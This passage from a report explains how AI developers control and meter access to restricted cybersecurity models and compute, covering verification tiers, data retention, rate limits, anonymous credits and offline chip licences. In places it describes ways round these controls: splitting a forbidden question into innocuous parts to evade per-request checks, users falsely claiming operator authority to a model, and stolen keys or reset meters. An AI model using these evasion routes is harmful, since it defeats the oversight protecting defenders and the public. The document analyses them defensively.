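Individuals can also apply for Daybreak, though normally only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and protect their account with a FIDO2 hardware security key. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet the account-security rules.

A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. When a user registers a new security key, the key sends signed information about its model so OpenAI can check that the type is acceptable. A user who removes their only qualifying key can lose access. Registering another key doesn't restore it, so they have to verify their identity and apply again.

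The rules for organisations are different, and weaker in one respect. A program that calls the API authenticates with a project key, which is a bearer credential. The company login that Red requires protects people's accounts but not a key stored in a program. GPT-6 Cyber's default allowlist requirement partly makes up for this. OpenAI doesn't list the same requirement for GPT-5.6 Cyber, so a stolen key for that model may work from anywhere unless the firm has set up an allowlist itself.

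### Clients, contractors and partners

Daybreak's ordinary terms prohibit resale, proxying, embedding the service in a product, and any downstream access for customers or other outsiders. The access is for internal security work, which OpenAI defines as "your own authorized team's work" and which specifically excludes security services that a company offers to others.

This is a serious problem for the security firm in the running example. Its contractors review code for clients, so it is selling a service even though no client uses the model. OpenAI lets users test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, which might cover a bank's security team examining a supplier's software. But a business that sells such tests seems to need a separate arrangement. The help pages also don't mention contractors, so the firm would be wise to ask OpenAI whether all eight count as part of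 its team.

In an earlier version of its help page, OpenAI told customers to keep this work in a separate organisation or workspace. Project settings now let a company separate internal work from customer traffic within one organisation. These settings make the ban easier to follow, but they don't stop a company from relaying strangers' requests, for example by connecting a public chatbot to the project's key.

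The separate arrangement is the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Cloudflare among the partners. They can use Blue or Red in work for clients. The clients help set the limits of that work but get no direct access to the model.

OpenAI's engineers help partners build and validate these services before launch, so OpenAI can examine how a service works without vetting every client who buys it. How much control this gives OpenAI depends on how tightly the service restricts its users. A button that ranks security alerts by urgency gives clients very little control over the model. A text box that accepted any question and showed the model's full answer would give them much of what a Daybreak customer has, without the vetting. OpenAI asks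 for "bounded product workflows and curated outputs", which would rule out such a product. In a managed service, the partner's own staff decide what to ask the model, so preventing misuse depends on their judgement.

### Changing the rules and cutting people off

Central control lets a developer change a permission without replacing customers' credentials. OpenAI can require Red for a new model and apply that rule to every existing Blue customer. It can also retire a model, and it plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from the API on 1 February 2027.

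A developer that checks every request centrally can also correct its own mistakes, though customers may lose access as a result. After finding a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and invited their owners to apply again. It apologised, but did not promise to restore anyone's access. A developer that had issued offline credentials to those people would have had to wait for the credentials to expire or find a way to deliver the cancellation.

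OpenAI can also temporarily suspend a whole organisation's access if its automated checks find suspicious activity above certain thresholds. If the organisation supplies a separate safety identifier for each user, OpenAI may suspend only the person concerned, after human review and warnings. *Cybersecurity checks* refers to a seven-day period, during which a customer can ask support to restore access early. If a firm supplies no identifiers, one contractor's behaviour could therefore leave the other seven without access for a week. This could happen even if the contractor was doing legitimate research, which OpenAI concedes its systems may flag.

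The firm can also withdraw permission. If a contractor leaves on day 30, the owner can turn off Daybreak for the contractor's project, although the change may take 15 minutes. That delay is probably harmless when someone leaves on good terms, but it is more worrying if a thief has a working key and an automated program ready to use it. Turning off a shared project, like turning off a shared key, stops everyone who uses it.

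### What the server sees

A central server has to receive the prompt, and in security work the prompt may contain very sensitive information, such as a client's source code or a description of an unfixed flaw. Logging prompts helps the developer detect abuse, but an intruder who gained access to the log could read those secrets.

Some customers therefore ask for zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep prompts or responses after processing a request. Daybreak doesn't include this by default, so customers have to seek separate approval. Zero data retention can make misuse harder to detect when it is visible only across many requests. An attacker could split a job into twenty harmless-looking questions, and a system that checks each one separately and keeps no record might let them all through.

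OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposes a compromise called Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps its prompts and responses on infrastructure it controls, or stores them with OpenAI, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Automated systems examine related requests together. If they find a problem, OpenAI's staff learn its category and severity but don't see the text. The customer can investigate and choose to share more, perhaps to appeal a suspension.

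API projects that combine GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention generally have to use this system. It reduces what OpenAI's staff can read, but the model still has to process the prompt in readable form, and the customer has to trust OpenAI's account of how the system works. A reviewer who can't read the prompts will also find it harder to recognise a false alarm. OpenAI may withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers, with written notice. In one version, reserved for severe risks, staff may read content that OpenAI's classifiers have flagged.

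Anthropic at first chose a stricter policy. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to require 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, which it considered "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and feared losing business if competitors did not follow. It has since moved towards letting companies with zero-retention policies keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers.

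### Depending on one service

If a customer can't reach the server, none of its contractors can use the model, even if their permission is valid. The same happens if the developer withdraws the model. When OpenAI expanded Daybreak in June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "remain[ed] sidelined", according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners*. A firm that relied on one of those models needed an alternative, and might have had to apply for approval again in the middle of a job, because approval from one developer does not carry over to another.

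Central control also gives the developer influence over its customers' competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now need access to models too. If two firms bid for the same contract and only one has Red, the developer has affected the outcome, perhaps without knowing that the contract exists. Clear criteria and a proper appeals process would make this less troubling, but OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed identity check or explain the checks behind it.

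### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April, it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. The eleven outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access.

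The members were to use the model for defensive work, such as finding flaws in their own software and in open-source code. They would share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those rates, the example firm's allowance of 10 million tokens a day would cost between $250 and $1,250 a day, depending on the mix of input and output.

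Anthropic wanted defenders to have a head start before similar models became widely available. By June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced about 150 new members. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that the new members included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. It also cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access.

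The April announcement is much less specific than Daybreak's help pages about passing on access. It lists the organisations and the kind of work, but contains no rule on whether a member's contractors may use the model or how a member should separate their permissions. Such matters are easier to settle privately with a few well-known members than in a larger programme. Anthropic has since replaced the single group with a more formal system. On 6 October 2026 it expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers and said that Glasswing's members would move to the Specialized Access tier. Security professionals can apply for the tier that suits their work.

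### Access through a cloud platform

Glasswing members could use Mythos Preview through Anthropic's API or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program also covers linked cloud accounts.

A customer who uses a model through a platform still needs the developer's approval. To get Daybreak on Amazon Bedrock, for example, a customer has to ask its Amazon account team for access and also pass OpenAI's normal review. In OpenAI's own API, a customer names the model and sets the Daybreak tier separately, while on Bedrock the Blue version of GPT-5.6 Sol has its own model name. OpenAI lists Bedrock model names only for GPT-5.6 models, so customers may have fewer models to choose from there.

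Because two companies are involved, a customer needs to know which one keeps the logs, which can see the prompts, and which to call when a contractor's access must end immediately. OpenAI's help pages explain how to get approval for Bedrock but don't cover these points. The allowlist and project settings described above are part of OpenAI's API and may not apply to a firm's traffic on Amazon's platform.

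### Permissions that the model has to interpret

Some limits exist only as instructions to the model. An operator that builds a product on a hosted model usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's messages. A shop might tell the model to discuss only its products, and a fiction site might allow adult themes that the model would avoid by default.

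One published rule limits how far operators can pass such permissions on to users. Operators may restrict or expand the model's default behaviour and may let users change it too, but they can never give users more latitude than they have themselves. *Operator Permission Delegation Framework*, published by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, attributes this rule to OpenAI's usage policies. That attribution is doubtful because the wording closely resembles a passage in the constitution Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models, with ChatGPT's name in place of Claude's.

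The rule has the same form as the one for certificate chains, but to apply it, a model has to read the operator's instructions and the user's message and judge whether the user is asking for too much, rather than simply compare two scopes. A user might claim to own the site, or say that the operator changed the rules this morning, and the model could accept the claim. But no such message can enable Red for a project, because the server reads that setting from its own records.

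Still, a server setting can't express everything an operator wants. Software that compares names and dates can't determine whether a question is about the shop's products or whether a story has become too explicit, because both depend on what the text means. A separate classifier can help, but it also has to interpret text and will sometimes be wrong.

Daybreak combines the two methods. The server decides whether a request may reach a Cyber model, and the model's training affects how it answers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* quotes OpenAI as saying that the first version was "primarily trained to be more permissive on security-related tasks" and was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Much of the extra permission was therefore in that version's weights, and the server controlled it by controlling who could call the model.

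An operator can divide its own limits in a similar way. The firm can keep client B's files out of a contractor's tools. It can use the system prompt for softer instructions, such as asking the model to concentrate on login flaws, because an occasional failure to follow them would only waste time.

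## Limiting how much each party may use

The security firm in the running example is allowed to use up to 10 million tokens a day. A developer could instead limit the number of requests, the money spent or the amount of computation. Each of these units leaves out some aspect of use that another measures.

### Requests, tokens, money and computation

Requests are the easiest unit to count, but a one-line question and a review of 500 files each count as one request. Some models on Amazon Bedrock, including Claude Opus 4.8, have token quotas but no request limit, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*.

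Tokens track the work more closely, though providers count them differently. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets separate limits for input and output and excludes most cached input (stored from an earlier request). With a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute, a customer that draws 80% of its input from the cache can therefore process 10 million. Amazon Bedrock also excludes tokens read from a cache, but it can combine input and output in one quota. It multiplies output tokens by a "burndown rate" before counting them toward that quota, according to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*. A contract for "10 million tokens a day" should therefore specify which tokens count.

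A money limit covers input, output and different models with a single figure and protects the customer from a surprise bill, but it limits use more loosely. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview's output tokens at five times its input tokens, so a daily budget large enough for 10 million output tokens could instead buy 50 million input tokens. Contractors who mostly submit code for review could therefore process several times the intended amount. A price cut would let them process even more.

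Computation is closest to what the developer supplies, and it allows a fair comparison between large and small models. But customers see only the text going in and out, so they can't easily check the bill. Limits on computation make more sense when the model runs on someone else's hardware, where a meter on the chip might count the computation without reading the text. The limits also become looser if newer models do more with the same computation.

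### The token bucket

A cap must also specify the period it covers. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* distinguishes rate limits, which control how quickly a customer can use the API, from monthly limits on total use. If a daily counter simply resets at midnight, a contractor with a ceiling of 2 million tokens could use 2 million at 23:59 and another 2 million two minutes later.

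A common way to avoid this is the token bucket. The "tokens" in its name are units of allowance, which might stand for requests, dollars or pieces of text. The bucket holds at most *B* units and refills at a steady rate of *r* units a second. If it held *L* units *t* seconds ago, and nobody has used any since, it now holds:

level = min(B, L + r·t)

A request that needs *c* units passes if *c* ≤ level, and the server then subtracts *c* from the level. Otherwise the customer has to wait for the bucket to refill.

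Suppose the firm gives a contractor a bucket of 200,000 tokens that refills at 2 million a day, or about 23 a second. When the bucket is full, the contractor can send a 200,000-token job all at once, but the empty bucket then takes 2.4 hours to fill. Over any 24 hours, the contractor can use at most 2.2 million tokens: the full bucket plus a day's refill. A developer that wants a strict limit of 2 million has to keep a daily count too, or slow the refill.

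Anthropic uses token buckets and warns that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. Its rate limits are far too high to substitute for the firm's allowance. Even the lowest standard limit for its Fable 5 models, 500,000 input tokens a minute, would let the firm submit 10 million tokens in 20 minutes.

### Budgets inside budgets

The firm has one budget, each contractor has a smaller one, and a contractor's scanning program might have a smaller one still. Together they form a tree. A request of cost *c* passes only if

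used + c ≤ cap

for the party that sends it and for everyone above that party. If the request passes at every level, the server adds *c* to all of those counters. If it fails at any level, the server adds nothing.

Suppose that by late afternoon four contractors have each used their full 2 million tokens, a fifth has used 1.8 million, and the other three have used none. The firm's counter stands at 9.8 million. Four more requests arrive in this order:

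| Request | Contractor's total would be | Firm's total would be | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 asks for 50,000 | 2.05 million | 9.85 million | Refused: over the contractor's ceiling |
| Contractor 5 asks for 150,000 | 1.95 million | 9.95 million | Passes |
| Contractor 6 asks for 100,000 | 0.1 million | 10.05 million | Refused: over the firm's cap |
| Contractor 6 asks for 50,000 | 0.05 million | 10 million | Passes |

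The eight ceilings add up to 16 million, but the shared counter still limits the firm to 10 million. Anthropic applies the same rule to workspaces, the subdivisions of a customer's account: "Organization-wide limits always apply, even if workspace limits add up to more."

Contractor 6 has done nothing wrong and has used almost none of its 2 million ceiling, but it can do no more work today. A contractor is guaranteed only what would be left if all the others reached their ceilings. The other seven could use 14 million between them, so the guarantee is zero. To guarantee everyone 1 million, the firm would have to lower all eight ceilings to about 1.28 million, barely more than an equal split.

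The firm has to set aside the isolated contractor's 2 million in advance, which leaves 8 million for the other seven contractors, even on days when the isolated site uses very little.

Hosted services generally let customers set limits at two levels, the organisation and its projects or workspaces. The scanning program would need a third level, which the firm could add by running a gateway that keeps its own count of usage. Anthropic provides an interface that lets such a gateway read the current limits and set those of each workspace, so that the gateway's figures and Anthropic's stay consistent.

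### A hundred requests at once

Applying the rule for a tree requires knowing how many tokens a request will use. The server can count the input tokens when the request arrives, but it can't count the output tokens until the answer is complete. The simplest solution is to add up the tokens then.

That solution fails when many requests run in parallel. Suppose the firm's counter is just below its daily limit of 10 million tokens, and its software sends 100 requests at once, each of which could use up to 50,000 tokens. The server checks the same counter for each request, finds it below the limit and lets the request through. The firm could end the day almost 5 million tokens over its limit.

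The server can prevent this by reserving the maximum first and refunding the rest. The customer states the longest answer it will accept, usually in a field called max_tokens. The server adds the input to get the request's maximum cost, *m*, and checks:

used + reserved + m ≤ cap

If 100,000 tokens remain and each request reserves 50,000, only two of the 100 requests can start. If each uses only 8,000, the server releases the other 84,000, and a third can start. The server must check the balance and reserve the tokens in one indivisible step, because otherwise two servers that read the same counter at the same moment could both reserve the last 50,000 tokens.

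When a request starts, AWS Bedrock deducts the input tokens plus max_tokens, the request's output limit, from the quota. It adjusts the deduction as the model generates output, then returns the unused tokens. Microsoft's documentation for the data platform Databricks describes a similar reservation for output.

However, reservations can block requests that would have fitted within the limit. AWS re:Post's *TPM RPM quota monitoring dashboard for Amazon Bedrock* gives the example of a customer who sends 1,000 tokens to a Claude Sonnet model without setting max_tokens. Bedrock reserves 65,000 tokens, which is the 1,000 sent plus the model's maximum output of 64,000. The answer takes only 100, so 63,900 tokens were reserved but unused. Setting a lower max_tokens would fix this but could cut off a long answer.

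A service can also enforce the limit while the model is answering. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* describes a second Bedrock endpoint that stops the model mid-answer if the customer runs out of output quota. Anthropic counts output as the model produces it and ignores max_tokens, so customers can set a high maximum without wasting any of their rate limit. But a burst of long answers can begin before any of their output has counted toward the limit.

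### Hard stops and alerts

A "budget" in a provider's console may block requests or only send an email, and OpenAI's project budgets have done both at different times. In May 2024 they rejected requests above the monthly limit, according to the blog post *15th May 2024* by software developer Willison (2024). A later thread on OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes documentation that describes the same budgets as "soft spending thresholds" and warns that requests will continue.

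OpenAI's *Spend limits* now lets an owner choose whether usage stops at a monthly amount. Entering the amount doesn't create a hard stop by itself, so an owner who wants one also has to turn on "Enforce a hard limit". Even then, OpenAI may process a little extra usage before the limit takes effect.

Google has two systems for capping spending. For the Gemini API, customers can cap each project's monthly spending, but the cap takes about ten minutes to act, and they pay for anything used in the meantime. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* describes a developer whose charges reportedly rose by $200 in 20 minutes, even after the developer had deleted every API key. Google also sets its own cap on the customer's whole billing account, according to its *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. The other system, described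 in Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, covers one service in one project. According to IT Brief UK, a triggered cap stays in force until someone lifts it manually.

| Control | What it covers | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Organisation or project | Sends a notification; requests continue |
| OpenAI hard limit | Organisation or project | Requests fail, after a short delay |
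| Anthropic tier cap ($500 to $200,000 a month) | Organisation | Requests fail until next month or a higher limit |
| Anthropic limit set by the customer | Organisation or workspace | Requests fail until the reset or a higher limit |
| Gemini API project cap | Project | Stops use after about ten minutes |
| Google Cloud spend cap | One service in one project | Pauses the service, after a delay |

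These controls apply to projects and workspaces rather than to individual keys, so a firm that wants a limit for each contractor should give each one a separate project or workspace. With Anthropic, it should avoid the default workspace, which can't have a spending limit.

Google Cloud's caps can't reproduce the whole tree because a single cap can't cover several projects. The firm could cap each of its eight contractors, but not their combined spending. Reseller accounts can't use the caps at all, which is awkward for intermediaries and their customers. The caps are based on estimated cost before discounts, and Google recommends setting them slightly below the real maximum.

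All the spending limits in the table are monthly, so a contractor could spend a month's budget on the first day. Bedrock has daily token quotas, but the firm would probably have to enforce its own daily limits at a gateway.

### Vouchers that hide the user

Every counter described so far is tied to an account, so the provider can link all of a customer's requests and build a record of the customer's work. Cryptographers have designed usage caps that don't create such a record.

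The oldest approach uses blind signatures, with which an issuer signs a number without seeing it. The result works like a prepaid voucher. In the RSA signature system, the issuer publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. The numbers are chosen so that raising a value to the power *d* and then to the power *e*, and keeping only the remainder after division by *N*, gives back the original value. Patton (2026), in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, gives the formula that disguises the voucher's serial number *m* with a random number *r*:

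m′ = m·rᵉ mod N

In a toy example, *N* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7. The user picks the serial number 5 and the random number 2, computes 5 × 2³ = 40, and sends the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 7. The issuer signs this by computing 7⁷, which leaves a remainder of 28. The user divides 28 by 2 to remove the disguise, which gives the signature 14. Anyone can check the signature, because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, the serial number. The issuer saw only the 7, which could have come from a different serial number and a different random number. Real systems use much larger numbers and process the serial number before signing it.

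The developer could enforce the limit of 10 million tokens a day by giving the firm 200 vouchers each day, each valid for one request of up to 50,000 tokens. When a contractor uses one, the server checks the signature and adds the serial number to a list so nobody can use it again. The server can't link a voucher to the firm it came from. But the firm has to divide the vouchers among its contractors in advance or hand them out as contractors ask, and a request that needs only 500 tokens still uses a whole voucher.

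Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) would replace the many vouchers with one credential. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies a credential that its holder can show a fixed number of times without the server being able to link the showings. An IETF working group developed the design but stopped in July 2026. According to the published history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), the group could not produce an attractive version that would keep uses unlinkable even to someone with a quantum computer.

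The weakness is in the tags that ARC uses to catch double spending. Each tag depends on a secret that stays the same across all of a holder's requests. Patton explains that a quantum computer could work backwards from one tag and recognise others made with the same secret, so someone who stored the tags today could link the requests years later. With blind RSA, a quantum attacker could forge vouchers but couldn't link old ones to the people who received them.

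*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) describes a rival design, ACT, that also keeps past uses unlinkable. Each credential has a hidden balance. To spend credits, the holder reveals a one-time number and proves that the balance is large enough. The server records the number so that the old credential can't be reused, and helps the holder create a new one with the remaining credits. The server learns how much the holder spent but not how much is left.

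Each credential allows only one request at a time, because the holder has to wait for a new one before making another request. This prevents the burst of 100 parallel requests, though a client can hold several credentials. As Schlesinger and Meunier (2026) point out in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens*, the server can also revoke a credential without identifying anyone by refusing to supply the next one. The same company has to issue and check the credits, so a cloud platform couldn't check the developer's credits independently.

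Schlesinger and Meunier name access to AI models as a possible use of Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT). In the IETF presentation *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, Schlesinger said that Cloudflare and Google were exploring ACT as a way to limit AI agents' requests. The February 2026 specifications were individual drafts, not agreed standards.

### Making a double spend reveal the secret

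In *ZK API Usage Credits* (2026), Crapis and Buterin propose a stronger penalty for cheating. Their design lets users pay AI providers anonymously, but it includes a rate-limiting nullifier that exposes a user's secret key if they use the same slot twice.

A user has a secret key *k* and numbered slots, one for each request. For slot *i*, the user's software computes *a* = Hash(*k*, *i*), where a hash is a function that turns its input into a practically unpredictable number. It also hashes the request itself to get *x*, and sends the server *x* and

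y = k + a·x

This is the equation of a straight line, and each request reveals one point on it. Suppose *k* is 7 and *a* is 3, again using toy numbers. A request with *x* = 2 gives *y* = 13. The server can't work out *k* from that point, because a line with *k* = 9 and *a* = 2 would also pass through it. If the user uses the same slot for a different request with *x* = 5, the server receives *y* = 22. Two points determine the line, so the server can calculate *a* = (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3 and then *k* = 13 − 3 × 2 = 7.

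Each request also includes a nullifier, Hash(*a*), which is the same every time a user uses a given slot, so the server can recognise when a slot is reused. Anyone who recovers *k* can claim the user's deposit. Users who send only one request per slot stay anonymous.

Crapis and Buterin combine this with the reserve-and-refund method. A user first places a deposit *D* in a contract on a blockchain. Each request reserves a maximum price, C_max, and the server signs a refund for whatever the request doesn't use. With slots numbered from 0, the user can spend slot *i* only if

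(i + 1)·C_max ≤ D + R

where *R* is the total of refunds so far. With a deposit of $100 and a maximum price of $1, a user can make 100 requests before counting refunds. If the first ten cost only 20 cents each, the refunds come to $8 and pay for eight more. The user sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the sum holds and that the deposit exists without revealing whose deposit it is.

The design includes a second deposit, which users can lose for harmful use. If a user asks for help building a weapon, for example, the provider can destroy this deposit but can't keep the money, so it doesn't profit from false accusations. The public can see how often the provider destroys deposits. A determined attacker could still accept losing the deposit to get an answer.

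Some replies to the proposal were sceptical. A former Hugging Face engineer said that response times and answer lengths might still let the server link a user's requests, and suggested selling answers in a few fixed sizes. The engineer estimated that this would waste 20–40% of the cost. Fixed sizes would also remove the temptation to issue refunds that are too small, which anonymous users can't dispute without giving up their anonymity. Another respondent argued that the prompts themselves would eventually identify a regular user, and that AI companies have to know their customers. A developer then built a demonstration, but it left out the anonymous rate limiting and the penalty for cheating.

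Anonymous credits suit ordinary models better than restricted ones. A developer could vet a security firm before selling it credits, but couldn't later tell which customer had sent a suspicious request. If an attacker split a forbidden question into twenty innocent-looking ones, the developer couldn't connect them either.

### Safety and the size of the cap

Caps are most useful against misuse that requires volume. Someone who wants to train an imitation of a model, for example, must collect a great many of its answers. If that took 1 billion tokens, one contractor limited to 2 million a day would need 500 days. The whole firm would need 100 days, but its permission lasts only 90.

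Caps do very little to stop a single harmful request. Working attack code might take 5,000 tokens, or 0.25% of one contractor's daily cap. A cap low enough to prevent that would also be too low for a code review.

Caps also limit the damage from a stolen key. A thief with one contractor's key could use up to 2 million tokens a day, but most of the firm's allowance would remain for its other contractors. If a contractor who normally uses 300,000 tokens a day reaches the cap at three in the morning, the firm has reason to investigate. An alert set well below the cap may be more useful than the cap itself for detecting unusual use.

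A party with fifty accounts, each with the firm's allowance, could collect the billion tokens in two days without exceeding the limit on any account. Willison (2026), in *26th July 2026*, summarises Matt Lenhard's investigation of a market in which resellers already pool accounts. They obtain keys through free trials and sometimes stolen credit cards, and use open-source software to spread customers' requests across the keys.

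Providers can make it slower to acquire many accounts with high limits. Anthropic starts many new organisations on lower limits, partly to prevent fraud. In April 2026 Google capped new paying Gemini accounts at $250 and reserved its highest tier for customers who had spent $1,000 and waited 30 days. Such rules hinder someone who needs many high-limit accounts quickly, but are less of an obstacle to someone who can open accounts early and wait, or who steals accounts that already have high limits.

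Deposits have a similar weakness, since a well-funded party can open fifty accounts, pay a deposit on each, and get the money back later. To limit that party to one allowance, the developer has to find out that the same people control all fifty accounts, and anonymous credits would make that harder.

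## Licences that work without contacting the issuer

All the caps described so far depend on a server that receives the requests. The isolated site has no connection to one, so the machine there has to check permission and count usage itself, using a licence that somebody brings in from outside.

Suppose all eight contractors in the running example move to isolated sites. Their machines can't share a counter, so the firm has to divide its daily 10 million tokens in advance. An equal split gives each contractor 1.25 million a day, or 8.75 million for a seven-day licence. If three contractors are idle on Tuesday, 3.75 million tokens go unused, and a busy colleague can't borrow them.

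### What the licence contains

An offline licence is a small signed file. A contractor's licence for the third week might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer's signature | Made with the developer's private key | Anyone could write a licence |
| Device | Machine 417 | One licence would work on any number of machines |
| Scope | Restricted model, code review | The contractor could spend the allowance on anything |
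| Allowance | 8.75 million tokens | Use would have no limit until the licence expired |
| Validity | Days 15 to 21 | The contractor could save the licence for years |
| Serial number | 3 | The contractor could load the same licence repeatedly |

The machine uses the developer's public key to check the signature, which covers all the other fields. It compares the device number with its own and the dates with its clock. The serial number must be higher than that of any licence the machine has already used. If every check passes, the machine stores the new serial number and then adds 8.75 million tokens to its meter. If it added the tokens first, the contractor could cut the power before the serial number was stored and load the licence a second time.

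The signature shows that the developer issued the licence, but the check also relies on the stored public key, the device number, the record of serial numbers, the meter and the clock. All of these are inside a machine the contractor can open. With a central server, they would be in the developer's own data centre.

The firm could sign its contractors' licences itself, using a certificate chain. But each machine checks only its own chain, so if the firm signed sixteen licences for 1.25 million tokens a day, all sixteen would pass and the firm could use 20 million tokens a day. To enforce the total, a developer has to sign each machine's licence itself, or collect the meter readings later and penalise any excess.

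### A licence for an AI chip

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes an offline licence for AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run large models. The United States restricts exports of these chips, and the agency in charge had asked for technical ways to support the restrictions. Under Petrie's design, a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out. Manufacturers might be able to add the design to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip.

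When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware. This prevents the owner from installing a modified version that lacks the licence check. To stop the owner from installing an old version that the manufacturer signed before licensing existed, the chip also stores a minimum version number, which can only go up, and won't run anything older.

The chip then looks in its memory for an unused licence. Each of Petrie's licences contains a device number, a licence number, an allowance and a regulator's signature. The chip checks that the device number is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used, and that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example). It checks the signature with the regulator's public key. This key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer's signature on the firmware protects the key from changes.

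If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and does no computation. If one passes, the chip records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The meter counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a processor's work. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under seven days. All AI chips can count clock cycles, and the count closely follows how long the chip has been in use. This is enough for Petrie, who wants to turn whole chips on or off.

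A chip that loses power also loses its unused allowance, because keeping it would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner can't. Every restart therefore uses up a licence. The chip may also have little room to record used licences. Petrie suggests using spare eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can burn but never restore, and estimates that a chip might have tens or hundreds of them. If each licence burned one fuse, 100 fuses would last almost two years with weekly licences and no restarts, but only 100 days if the chip restarted daily. Larger allowances would save fuses, but would also let a chip run for longer after the regulator stopped issuing licences.

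Petrie suggests that a chip without suitable memory generate a request containing random data each time it starts. The owner sends the request to the regulator, which signs and returns it. An old reply won't work because the next request contains different data. At an isolated site, however, someone would have to carry a request out and a reply back after every restart. With ordinary licences, the owner can send the regulator a list of device numbers, by email if necessary, and bring back several licences at once.

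Petrie gives a rough estimate of three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version. The work would probably be simpler than building the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, which had to detect a particular type of computation. Nvidia's product brief for its H100 chip describes signed firmware and protection against old versions. Petrie infers from this that the chip has the essential features, but did not have access to its internal design.

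### What to count and how to stop

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviews this and other ways to build controls into AI chips. Like an earlier report by Kulp and others, it divides a licensing system into a licence that sets an amount of work, a meter that measures the work done, and a throttling action that limits the chip when the amount runs out.

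Throttling can stop a chip completely, as in Petrie's design, or slow it down. A slowed chip might let a contractor finish a report while waiting for a new licence, and it would make training a large model impractical. But someone could still use a slowed chip to get an answer to a harmful question, so a developer worried about single requests would want a complete stop.

The meter could measure arithmetic operations, energy, or data moving to memory or between chips. Traffic between chips is a useful sign of large training runs, which usually spread their work over many chips. Modern chips already track many of these things to help engineers find performance problems, but users can reset the counters, which a licence would need to prevent.

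None of these meters counts tokens. A contractor with a limit on clock cycles would use up some of it while the chip waited for a question, and could get many more tokens from a small model than from a large one. To enforce the limit of 8.75 million tokens, the software that runs the model has to count them itself.

### Forged licences and stolen keys

An attacker who can't forge the developer's signature might replace the public key in the machine with their own, so that the machine accepts the attacker's licences. Petrie protects the key by making it part of the signed firmware, while O'Gara and colleagues suggest storing it in memory that nobody can modify. This memory is harder to attack, but it makes the key difficult to change if someone steals the matching private key.

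A thief with the private key can issue valid licences for any machine. Licences that expire quickly don't prevent this, because the thief can keep signing new ones. Petrie suggests requiring signatures on each licence from several regulators, or from a fraction of an approved group, such as two-thirds. If two of three regulators have to sign, a thief needs to steal two keys.

However, someone who steals the chip manufacturer's key can avoid the regulators by signing firmware that doesn't check for licences. A dishonest employee could do the same. A system that requires several signatures on a licence should therefore probably require them on firmware too.

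If someone steals the regulator's key, the manufacturer can release firmware with a new public key and raise the minimum version number. Every chip then has to install the update, and someone has to take it to any isolated site. A chip that doesn't get the update will continue to accept the thief's licences. Ordinary bugs pose the same problem. As Petrie points out, if one signed version has a flaw, owners can exploit it indefinitely on chips they haven't updated past that version.

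### Reset meters and clocks

A contractor could copy the machine's memory on Monday, use up the week's tokens, and restore the copy on Friday. Signing the memory's contents doesn't prevent this, because Monday's copy has a genuine signature.

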